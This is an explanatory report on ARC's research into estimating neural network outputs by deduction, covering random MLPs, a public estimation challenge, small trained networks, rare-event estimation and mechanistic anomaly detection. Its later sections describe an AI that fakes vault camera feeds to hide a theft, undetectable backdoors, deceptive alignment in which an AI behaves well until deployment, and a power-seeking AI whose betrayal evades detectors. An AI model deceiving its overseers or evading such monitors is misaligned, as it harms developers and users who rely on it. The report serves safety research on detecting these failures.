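The Alignment Research Center conjectures that deduction can always keep up, and calls this the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network $M_\theta(c,x)$ whose input has two parts. The context $c$ says which question we are asking, and $x$ is the random part, over which we want the average output. According to the principle, every network design $M$ has an estimator $G_M$, and for all weights $\theta$ there is some advice $\pi$, at most proportional in length to $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

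1. The estimator takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

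The right-hand side is the error of sampling, since averaging $N$ runs divides the variance by $N$, and here $N=1/\varepsilon^2$.

The context $c$ prevents the advice $\pi$ from simply containing the answer. Without a context, there would be only one average to estimate, and an estimator could meet the conditions on time and error by printing that number from the advice, without using the network's structure. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ averages, one for each context. Advice about as long as the weights is too short to list them all, so it has to contain something that helps with most contexts. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over random contexts, because someone who had seen the advice could choose a context it does not cover.

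Good advice is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm, which tracks the training process and builds up the advice along the way. This algorithm may take about as long as the training itself. Producing a network would then take about twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Neither version requires the estimator to check the advice. Suppose a developer generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Nothing in that network's structure explains why its average is so high, so the advice can only be a statement that the developer selected it this way, and the estimator has to rely on that statement. ARC accepts this because an explaining algorithm would have observed the selection, and because the condition on error already covers the advice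 that algorithm produces. Requiring checkable advice would mean giving the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the size of $\theta$, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

### Deduction and induction

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimate is deductive, because it follows from the structure of the network, while sampling is inductive, because it relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. In the earlier example of a network that returned 1 on all 100 tested inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a deductive estimator with no other information gives $100/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. The sampling estimate relies on there being some reason for the constant output, but doesn't identify that reason.

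ARC's intuition is that deduction can compete with sampling because any discrepancy between an estimate and the true value that is too large to be chance must come from structure, which advice can describe. For example, a crude argument might put the average output of a circuit with 100 input bits at 0.50 when it is really 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Given advice about those correlations, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

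Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Nothing explains the 49%, but the advice only needs to state that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings. This still counts as deduction, because the estimator draws no conclusion about settings it has not tried.

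If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator counts those results and assumes 50% for the remaining settings. Provided the outputs behave like coin tosses, its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. In this example, its typical error is at most half that of sampling, whatever the number of runs. ARC expects the advantage to be this small or smaller in many cases, so the general principle is only that the estimator matches sampling.

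The conjecture is still bold. Wu and colleagues point out in their work on wide random networks that it implies one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without running any games, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

A match would not be enough to predict rare failures. Suppose a network fails on one input in a billion and the budget allows a million runs. The second condition then permits a typical error of

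$$\sqrt{10^{-6}\times10^{-9}}\approx3\times10^{-8}$$

or about 30 times the failure rate. An estimator that always answered 0 would pass. This is why the third condition matters so much to ARC. Its researchers expect that a method which really does work by deduction, and which keeps up with sampling even on networks with no helpful structure, will do far better on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure.

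Hilton and colleagues hoped for a while to replace the informal third condition with an exact one. An estimator would meet it if its squared errors, added up over budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on, had a finite sum. Sampling does not meet it, because its squared errors are proportional to $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, and their sum grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does, which requires an advantage over sampling that grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget. AI systems could then have searched for estimators that met the exact condition, without anyone having to judge whether each one was mechanistic.

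An OpenAI model refuted this conjecture. Even if true, it would have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread test inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often keep the sum finite too, although they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues did find mechanistic estimators with a finite sum for several specific problems. They had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now consider that a strategic mistake, because AI systems had a good chance of soon settling such a precisely stated problem. They think the counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle itself.

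### Random half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC first tried the principle on problems that involve no neural network. One is to find what fraction of all directions in $n$-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of every one of $k$ random directions. If the $k$ conditions were independent, the answer would be $2^{-k}$, but random directions are never exactly perpendicular, so the conditions are slightly dependent.

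The algorithm in the Alignment Research Center's account starts with the constant 1 and handles the conditions one at a time. For each condition, it multiplies the current polynomial by a function that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. After the last condition, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. A larger computing budget permits a higher degree. In 100 dimensions, a budget of a million runs corresponds to polynomials of degree 3. On average over random directions, the result is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

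ARC has extended the method to estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, such as random 3-SAT, and the permanent of a table whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of counting solutions, because the estimator only has to be as accurate as sampling, on average over randomly generated problems.

### Wide random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues reported the first such result for neural networks with several layers. They consider untrained multilayer perceptrons whose weights and inputs are drawn at random from normal distributions. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over these inputs. The average across all such networks is zero by symmetry, but an individual network usually has an average well away from zero, which its weights determine.

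The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to some order $K$. The idea dates from 2022, but a straightforward version performs worse than sampling because it expands the activation function into an infinite series and keeps only the first few terms. In a network $n$ neurons wide, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping its higher powers leaves an error that remains at any width.

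Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more precise calculation for terms in which the same neuron occurs more than once. For odd $K$, they also track one number that summarises the next order of cumulants. With these changes, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. When they removed the changes, the error stopped falling as width increased.

The algorithm also had to use less computation. At width 256 there are $256^3$, or about 17 million, third cumulants to store, counting repeats. In a random network of width $n$, they can be written as combinations of tables with about $n^2$ entries instead of $n^3$. Working directly on those tables makes the algorithm about $n$ times faster without changing its answer.

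To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the two methods then take time of the order of

$$\underbrace{\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{sampling}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{cumulant propagation}}$$

Sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, each multiplying by matrices with $n^2$ entries. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function, and a target error $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. It ignores constant factors, so it guarantees an advantage over sampling only at sufficiently large widths.

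Experiments with ReLU networks show that ordinary widths can be large enough. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of ten million. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

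Cumulant propagation did best on rare events. Wu and colleagues created these by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability $p$. Sampling with $N$ runs has a typical error of about $\sqrt{p/N}$. When $p$ is below $1/N$, this error is larger than $p$, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. For probabilities around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs would be off by about ten times the true value. Cumulant propagation was still more accurate than sampling and three other methods at probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

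These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware. Most of the delay comes from minor steps that add little to the operation count, so better code would probably remove it. The loss of accuracy in deep networks is a more basic problem. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth cumulants.

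### Depth and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Each layer adds a small error that the next layers carry along. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with $L$ hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If so, what matters for accuracy is the depth of the network relative to its width.

A public contest has since tested this on a larger scale. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited others to improve on their algorithms for random networks. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a ReLU network and must estimate the average value of each final neuron within a fixed number of operations. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, multiplies the program's squared error by the share of the allowed operations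 it uses, or by a set minimum share if it uses less. Contestants may use any method, including sampling.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Runs that the budget allows | 32,000 | 65,000 | 66,000 |

The best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), describes how cumulant methods failed. In one team's tests, the gain from the organisers' third-cumulant program fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where its results were also unstable. The fourth-cumulant version ran out of memory. Random networks of this kind neither shrink nor magnify an error in the estimated averages,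 so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

Many of the successful entries used facts about the network to decide where to sample. For example, a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output when its input doubles, so an entry can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread so evenly that it gives the exact average of every polynomial up to degree 5. Another team first estimated from the weights which neurons are almost always active and which are almost always inactive. It treated the active ones as linear and the inactive ones as zero, and used its samples on the rest.

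Such methods mix deduction and induction. The fixed directions involve no randomness, but the estimate still assumes that the network behaves much the same between them as it does on them. Choosing which neurons to sample, on the other hand, uses deduction from the weights. The survey also covers only what contestants chose to publish. The leading entries had errors about a hundredth of those of the best documented entry, and their makers had published nothing by mid-August. With errors that small, a program may partly be reproducing chance errors in the organisers' reference values, which also come from sampling. Partly for this reason, AIcrowd planned to settle the rankings on new networks.

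For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the conjectured formula holds, this change reduces the relative error of estimates that use third cumulants by a factor of $8^3=512$.

In September 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard, published *Everything we tried*, which reports that cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on the new networks. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, as published, would have needed 3.7 times the permitted budget. 504aldo, who had Anthropic's Claude write all the code, brought it down to a quarter of the budget. The largest reduction came from regrouping the matrix multiplications so that fewer were needed for the same result. Compressing the contributions of earlier layers and using a faster way to multiply matrices reduced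 it further.

Tracking means and covariances alone gave a squared error of $3.9\times10^{-6}$. Adding third cumulants reduced it to $4.5\times10^{-8}$, and approximating the fourth halved that. The approximation uses 504aldo's observation that the required fourth cumulants are nearly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant for each layer. The constants come from measurements on eight other networks, and nobody has explained why the pattern holds, so this step is inductive although the rest of the method is deductive. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe a separate award for the method that most improves understanding, and state that finely tuned constants and heavy reliance on sampling count for less.

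The top entries on the September leaderboard were somewhat more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 60% as much computation. 504aldo did not know how they worked, but guessed that they represented the cumulants in an entirely different way. The September scores are provisional because submissions closed on 17 October, with the winners due on 15 November after a final run on unseen networks. Still, they show that a deductive method can beat sampling by a wide margin in a 16-layer network as well as in the shallow ones of the original experiments.

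### Why training changes the problem

Estimation is easier when a network's weights are random. In a wide random network, relations among many neurons at once are weak, so an algorithm can ignore all but the simplest relations. Training can remove this advantage by making a particular relation among many neurons strong.

Suppose 20 neurons each output 1 or −1, any 19 of them behave like independent coin tosses, and the product of all 20 is always 1. Then every covariance between two different neurons is zero, and so is every cumulant of 3 to 19 different neurons. An algorithm that tracks cumulants up to the fourth order would estimate the average of the product as 0, when it is 1. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about $3\times10^{41}$ groups of 20, too many for the algorithm to try them all. The advice $\pi$ would have to contain information of this kind, such as which 20 neurons form the group,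 which takes only about 200 bits to specify.

None of the successes described so far needed advice, because the weights were random and there was no learned structure to describe. The results therefore support the idea that deduction can match sampling once the structure is known, but they don't show whether anyone can find and write down the structure of a trained network. The rare events in these experiments are also mild, occurring when a quantity with a roughly bell-shaped distribution lands far out in its tail. A dangerous failure in a trained network might come from a separate branch that some unusual input activates, and a smooth approximation could miss that branch entirely.

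Wu and colleagues took a small step towards trained networks. Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights, so one can train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error. They trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their algorithm is reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random during training.

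In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also had a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained and the rest stay random. Ordinary cumulant propagation would not work for these networks because training could make high-order cumulants large. The method instead approximates the network by a polynomial and stores the coefficients as advice, which an algorithm could collect during training. Calculating the average output from those coefficients requires summing an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was far larger than the input, and was still looking for a faster way in other cases.

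For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as the sum of a structured part that training has selected and a random part. ARC has suggested that the advice could describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, but it doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. A short description of the weights would then help little in understanding the numbers the network actually uses.

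### AlgZoo: trained networks with 10 to 432 weights

The difficulty begins with very small networks. ARC's AlgZoo collection contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the Alignment Research Center has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a list of hidden values $h_t$:

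$$h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big)$$

After the last number, another table of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. With ideal weights, the hidden values after the first number are $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$, whose difference is $x_0$. After the second number they are

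$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$$

The score for the first position is $x_1-x_0$ and the score for the second is $x_0-x_1$, so the position holding the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained weights are not quite ideal. The difference between the two scores is a linear function of $x_0$ and $x_1$ in each of six regions. In four of them the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two the answer depends on whether two coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the boundary between the two answers very slightly, so that the network should fail on one input in

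$$2\pi\times2^{11}\approx13{,}000$$

The measured rate is very close to this estimate, which takes a few operations to compute. Confirming that accuracy would take tens of thousands of test runs.

The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, by the measure introduced earlier. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in absolute value, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in the four easy regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds 22. Training plausibly had to select the weights with about the same precision, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

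The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every linear region would take too much computation and too many bits. ARC's researchers shortened the work by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. Their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than they were for the smaller one. They understood it well enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

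The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, and is accurate 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what some of its neurons do. One pair keeps track of the largest number so far. When the input begins 3, 5, 4, the first neuron of the pair has the values 0, 3 and 5, and the second has 3, 2 and 0. The second neuron's value is the amount by which the newest number exceeds the previous maximum, and the two values add up to the current maximum. Other neurons compute the maximum with one position left out. These are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest as the maximum. A network built by hand from all ten such maxima, with 22 hidden neurons, reaches 99% accuracy.

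Five of the 16 neurons have a clear role, but most of the others have dense connections that fit no simple description. Even the five follow their roles only approximately, with larger errors for the more complicated roles. The researchers learned a good deal about how the network works but could not use this knowledge to estimate its accuracy adequately. When they released the AlgZoo collection, they challenged others to find a deductive method that matches sampling on this network. They wrote that success on most of the collection's larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

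Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little compute to run. A thousand runs take about six million operations, or a few milliseconds on a laptop, and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A deductive method has to do as well in the same time, on average over many versions of the network, since a single estimate could be close by luck. Rare failures would be a more favourable test for deduction, as they were with random weights, because sampling estimates them so poorly. But predicting how often this network makes a particular one-in-a-billion mistake would require knowing how the 11 unexplained neurons behave on unusual inputs, and controlling approximation errors that already prevent a good estimate of its ordinary accuracy.

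## Whether a revisable argument can support a safety claim

ARC's researchers cannot yet explain a trained network with 432 weights well enough to estimate its accuracy, but they have long had two uses in mind for explanations of much larger networks. Low probability estimation would estimate how likely a network is to fail in ways too rare to turn up in tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag an output that a network produced for a different reason than usual. Either could help a developer argue that a network is safe to deploy, but the argument would rest on presumptions that someone might later overturn.

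### A number for failures too rare to sample

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a case like the following. A developer can afford to run a model on 10,000 prompts and have a slow but reliable program check each response for signs of catastrophe. The program finds none. An analysis of the weights shows, however, that the model would cause a catastrophe if a prompt were extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. Each of these properties appears in two of the 10,000 prompts, though never all three together. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe per prompt is

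$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3=8\times10^{-12}$$

If people who write unkind prompts also tend to write untrue and unnecessary ones, the real rate could be a million times higher, and 10,000 prompts would still probably include no examples. The weights alone cannot establish such a correlation, because it depends on the people who write prompts. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the usual answer was that an estimate only had to reflect what the model had learned about the correlation. He found this reasonable, but it means giving up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model has usually learned nothing about how often the prompts that trigger such behaviour will occur.

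By mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a clearer answer. In his overview for ARC, Michael Winer allows sampling to learn about the inputs and requires deduction only for the model. Training has heavily adjusted the model's weights to make it look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has adjusted the outside world in this way. In the example, the developer could collect millions of prompts and measure how often the three properties occur together without running the model on any of them, if the properties can be recognised with little computation.

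A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. Wu and Hilton point out that this generalizes adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. If the estimate doesn't depend on finding a bad input, training against it could help remove failures that nobody can trigger in a test.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

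In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Instead of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event, in which the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, such as "tree". The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words in random order. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was then limited to computation equivalent to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

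Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution $q$, chosen to make the target token $t$ more common, and correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

$p$ is the original distribution, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the model outputs the token and 0 if not. If $q$ makes an input 1,000 times as likely as $p$ does, each sample of that input where the model outputs the token counts as a thousandth of a sample.

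The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolate to rare values, so they do not need to find an input that produces the token. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, records the last hidden state on each of $n$ inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then assumes that the parts are independent, so that any first part could occur with any second part. With $n = 65{,}536$, recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion synthetic states, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. A sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time.

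Importance sampling did best. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the simplest extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Matolcsi counts this as a negative result for ARC, since the method based on ARC's ideas lost to importance sampling, the baseline. Hilton agreed in a talk in October 2025 that methods that search for inputs were still ahead. The comparison was a weak test of deduction from the weights, though, because quadratic logit decomposition gets its data from sample runs and looks only at the last layer.

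There are also cases where searching must fail, such as Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives that output a probability of $2^{-256}$.

Later work changed the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* drops the correction and introduces a method that breaks a rare event into likelier steps. For example, if one in ten internal states gets past each of nine successive thresholds, the event has a probability of $10^{-9}$. The method keeps the states that come closest to producing the token, makes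 varied copies of them and repeats. The new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

For a safety claim, overestimating is better than underestimating, but the method is not guaranteed to also overestimate on another model. Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, who developed the newer method, do not offer its estimates as certificates either, partly because the method may find internal states that no real text would produce.

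Later work studies larger models and whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. For some questions, it took 10,000 or more attempts to get a harmful answer. The method pushes the model's internal state towards unsafe answers, samples from this altered model and corrects for the change, which takes 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics.

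All three approaches still rely on samples. They make rare failures easier to measure, but they don't help with a failure whose trigger the testers cannot produce. Deduction has outperformed sampling at estimating rare events in networks with random weights, but not yet in a trained language model.

### An alarm for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need a probability, because it examines each output as it occurs. In the standard example, from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through cameras. In a large set of trials during which nobody could tamper with the cameras, they always show the diamond. An explanation of this regularity would be that the AI's actions keep the diamond in place, and the diamond's presence produces the picture on each camera.

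If the AI let a thief take the diamond and fed the cameras a false picture, the images would look normal. But the usual explanation would no longer account for them, because it relies on the diamond staying in place. A detector that compared the AI's internal activity with that explanation would raise an alarm. This would avoid part of the specification problem, because nobody would have to define theft or tampering in advance.

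Existing detectors are much cruder. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those seen in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such techniques may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. Their experiments do not test ARC's version, which requires an explanation that nobody can yet produce. Winer concedes that nobody has turned that version into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now lists it as an optional part of its plan and has made it a lower priority.

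### Networks that hide their structure

A valid proof holds no matter who built the network. Even if an adversary supplies both the weights and the proof, a trusted checker will reject a proof of anything false. A heuristic estimate starts from the presumption that the network has no hidden structure, so an adversary can make the estimate wrong by building hidden structure into the network. This differs from the problem of cherry-picked arguments, which mislead an estimator about a network built without intent to deceive.

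*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering a few insignificant digits. On ordinary applications, the network is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

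One version works on any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network behaves differently only when an input contains a valid signature. Someone who can run the network but not inspect it has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original.

The other version stays hidden even when someone inspects the weights, though only for certain simple designs, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can distinguish the result from a network trained without tampering, even with access to the weights, the data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, as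 most proofs in cryptography do.

The result limits both proof and estimation, but with different consequences. Suppose that honestly trained networks of some kind are robust, and that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. An efficient program can't prove that a backdoored network is robust, because the claim is false. If it could prove that the honest networks are robust, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which would contradict the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. The program must therefore answer "don't know" for practically all of the honest networks too. An efficient heuristic estimator always gives an answer, which must be practically the same for both kinds of network. If it rates the honest networks as robust, it will also rate the backdoored ones as robust, with no indication that this is wrong.

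ARC's researchers studied the problem because a network could acquire something like a backdoor without any enemy. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored network to an AI system that behaves well in training and waits for signs that training is over. Ordinary training takes the part of the attacker. They analysed this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$.
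2. Chance selects an input $x^*$ to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ that gives a different output on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of the given kind. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. The defender trains several new networks to imitate the suspect one on random inputs. So few inputs are affected that most of the copies are trained on none of them and learn the original behaviour. If the suspect network's output on the current input differs from that of most copies, that input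 is probably the trigger.

This defence fails against a deceptive AI. If a network checks for signs of deployment, its trigger depends on its own reasoning and so isn't random, and copies trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Even within the game, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input and scramble the circuit so thoroughly that a defender with realistic computing power does hardly better than guessing. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves this and concludes that efficient defence is easier than learning, but impossible for functions rich enough to support this kind of scrambling.

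### Watching the network as it trains

ARC replies that a defender need not start from the finished network, because a developer can observe how ordinary training produces the weights. The record of that process is the counterpart of the attacker's secret key in the scrambled circuit, which would reveal the backdoor at once. Winer describes the idea as updating the advice every time the model learns something. If the model's plan for harm depended on a scientific fact that no human knew, the estimator would have acquired that fact when the model did.

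The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is a hard test of this reply. The company follows the agreed algorithm, so someone who recorded every training step would see an ordinary run. To notice anything wrong, the observer would also have to know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, that the company could prove it had drawn them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one of them needs to be honest. A developer that trains its own network can easily take such precautions, but the reply fails for a customer who receives a finished network.

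Defences other than monitoring are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each input, can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

The reply is more convincing for ordinary training, where nobody holds a key and the random numbers are really random. Even then, it assumes an algorithm that recognises structure as it forms, and none exists for realistic networks. It also assumes that someone monitors training from the beginning. Matolcsi notes that a company might only adapt a base model it had trained years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch. A safety claim of this kind therefore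 depends on the network's history, unlike a proof, which depends only on the weights.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi thinks ARC's ambitious plan has roughly zero chance of working, while his colleagues there usually put the chance at 10 to 20%. ARC still recommended his posts to its readers.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find the explanations. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without a formal language for them, and creating one would be a revolutionary achievement. Some statements may not have a simple argument at all. In 2025, his main worry was the Hadamard conjecture that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it, but neither they nor ARC's researchers had found a simple reason for it to be true. A colleague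 replied that ARC could aim lower at first, since a framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would quite likely be useful for something. The colleague agreed that the goal was daunting and wanted ARC to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them. The comparison with sampling has since made this easier.

Another objection is that a search for the best explanation of a model's behaviour may explain things that play no part in it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The search might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it reached anything to do with deception. The search also has to accept some facts without explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but it is unclear which facts these should be, and whether they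 should include the value of a queen in chess.

A defender of ARC's approach answered that training faces the same problem and solves it without anyone drawing a line, so a well-designed search for explanations might too. Matolcsi disagreed, because training favours whatever improves predictions, and explaining a hidden plan need not improve any. ARC's 2026 position is to explain everything except facts about the outside world, and to prefer simple facts when choosing what to take as given. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little information to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would not take it as given. ARC has not tested this answer, which is better than the one it had in 2025 but makes the first objection harder to meet, because there is now much more to explain.

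Anomaly detection can raise false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trials. His colleagues agreed that a simple detector would flag this. They expected such cases to be rare, but he thought even an unfamiliar drill might trigger the detector.

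ARC's proposed remedy relies on partial tampering producing inconsistent pictures. Suppose the AI has let the diamond be stolen and takes ten separate actions, each of which falsifies one of ten cameras. One can predict what the cameras would show for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of these actions. The pictures agree in only two cases, when the AI falsifies all the cameras or none. For an AI that honestly guards the diamond, removing some of its actions might lead to a theft, but all the cameras would show it. The test fails if the thief tries to falsify the cameras and the AI protects each one, because removing half of that protection also produces inconsistent pictures. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

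A detector that looks for unusual reasons behind an AI's behavior might also miss a betrayal. If an AI always does whatever will gain it the most power, it behaves well in training for the same reason that it later betrays its developers, so its reason for the betrayal may not look unusual.

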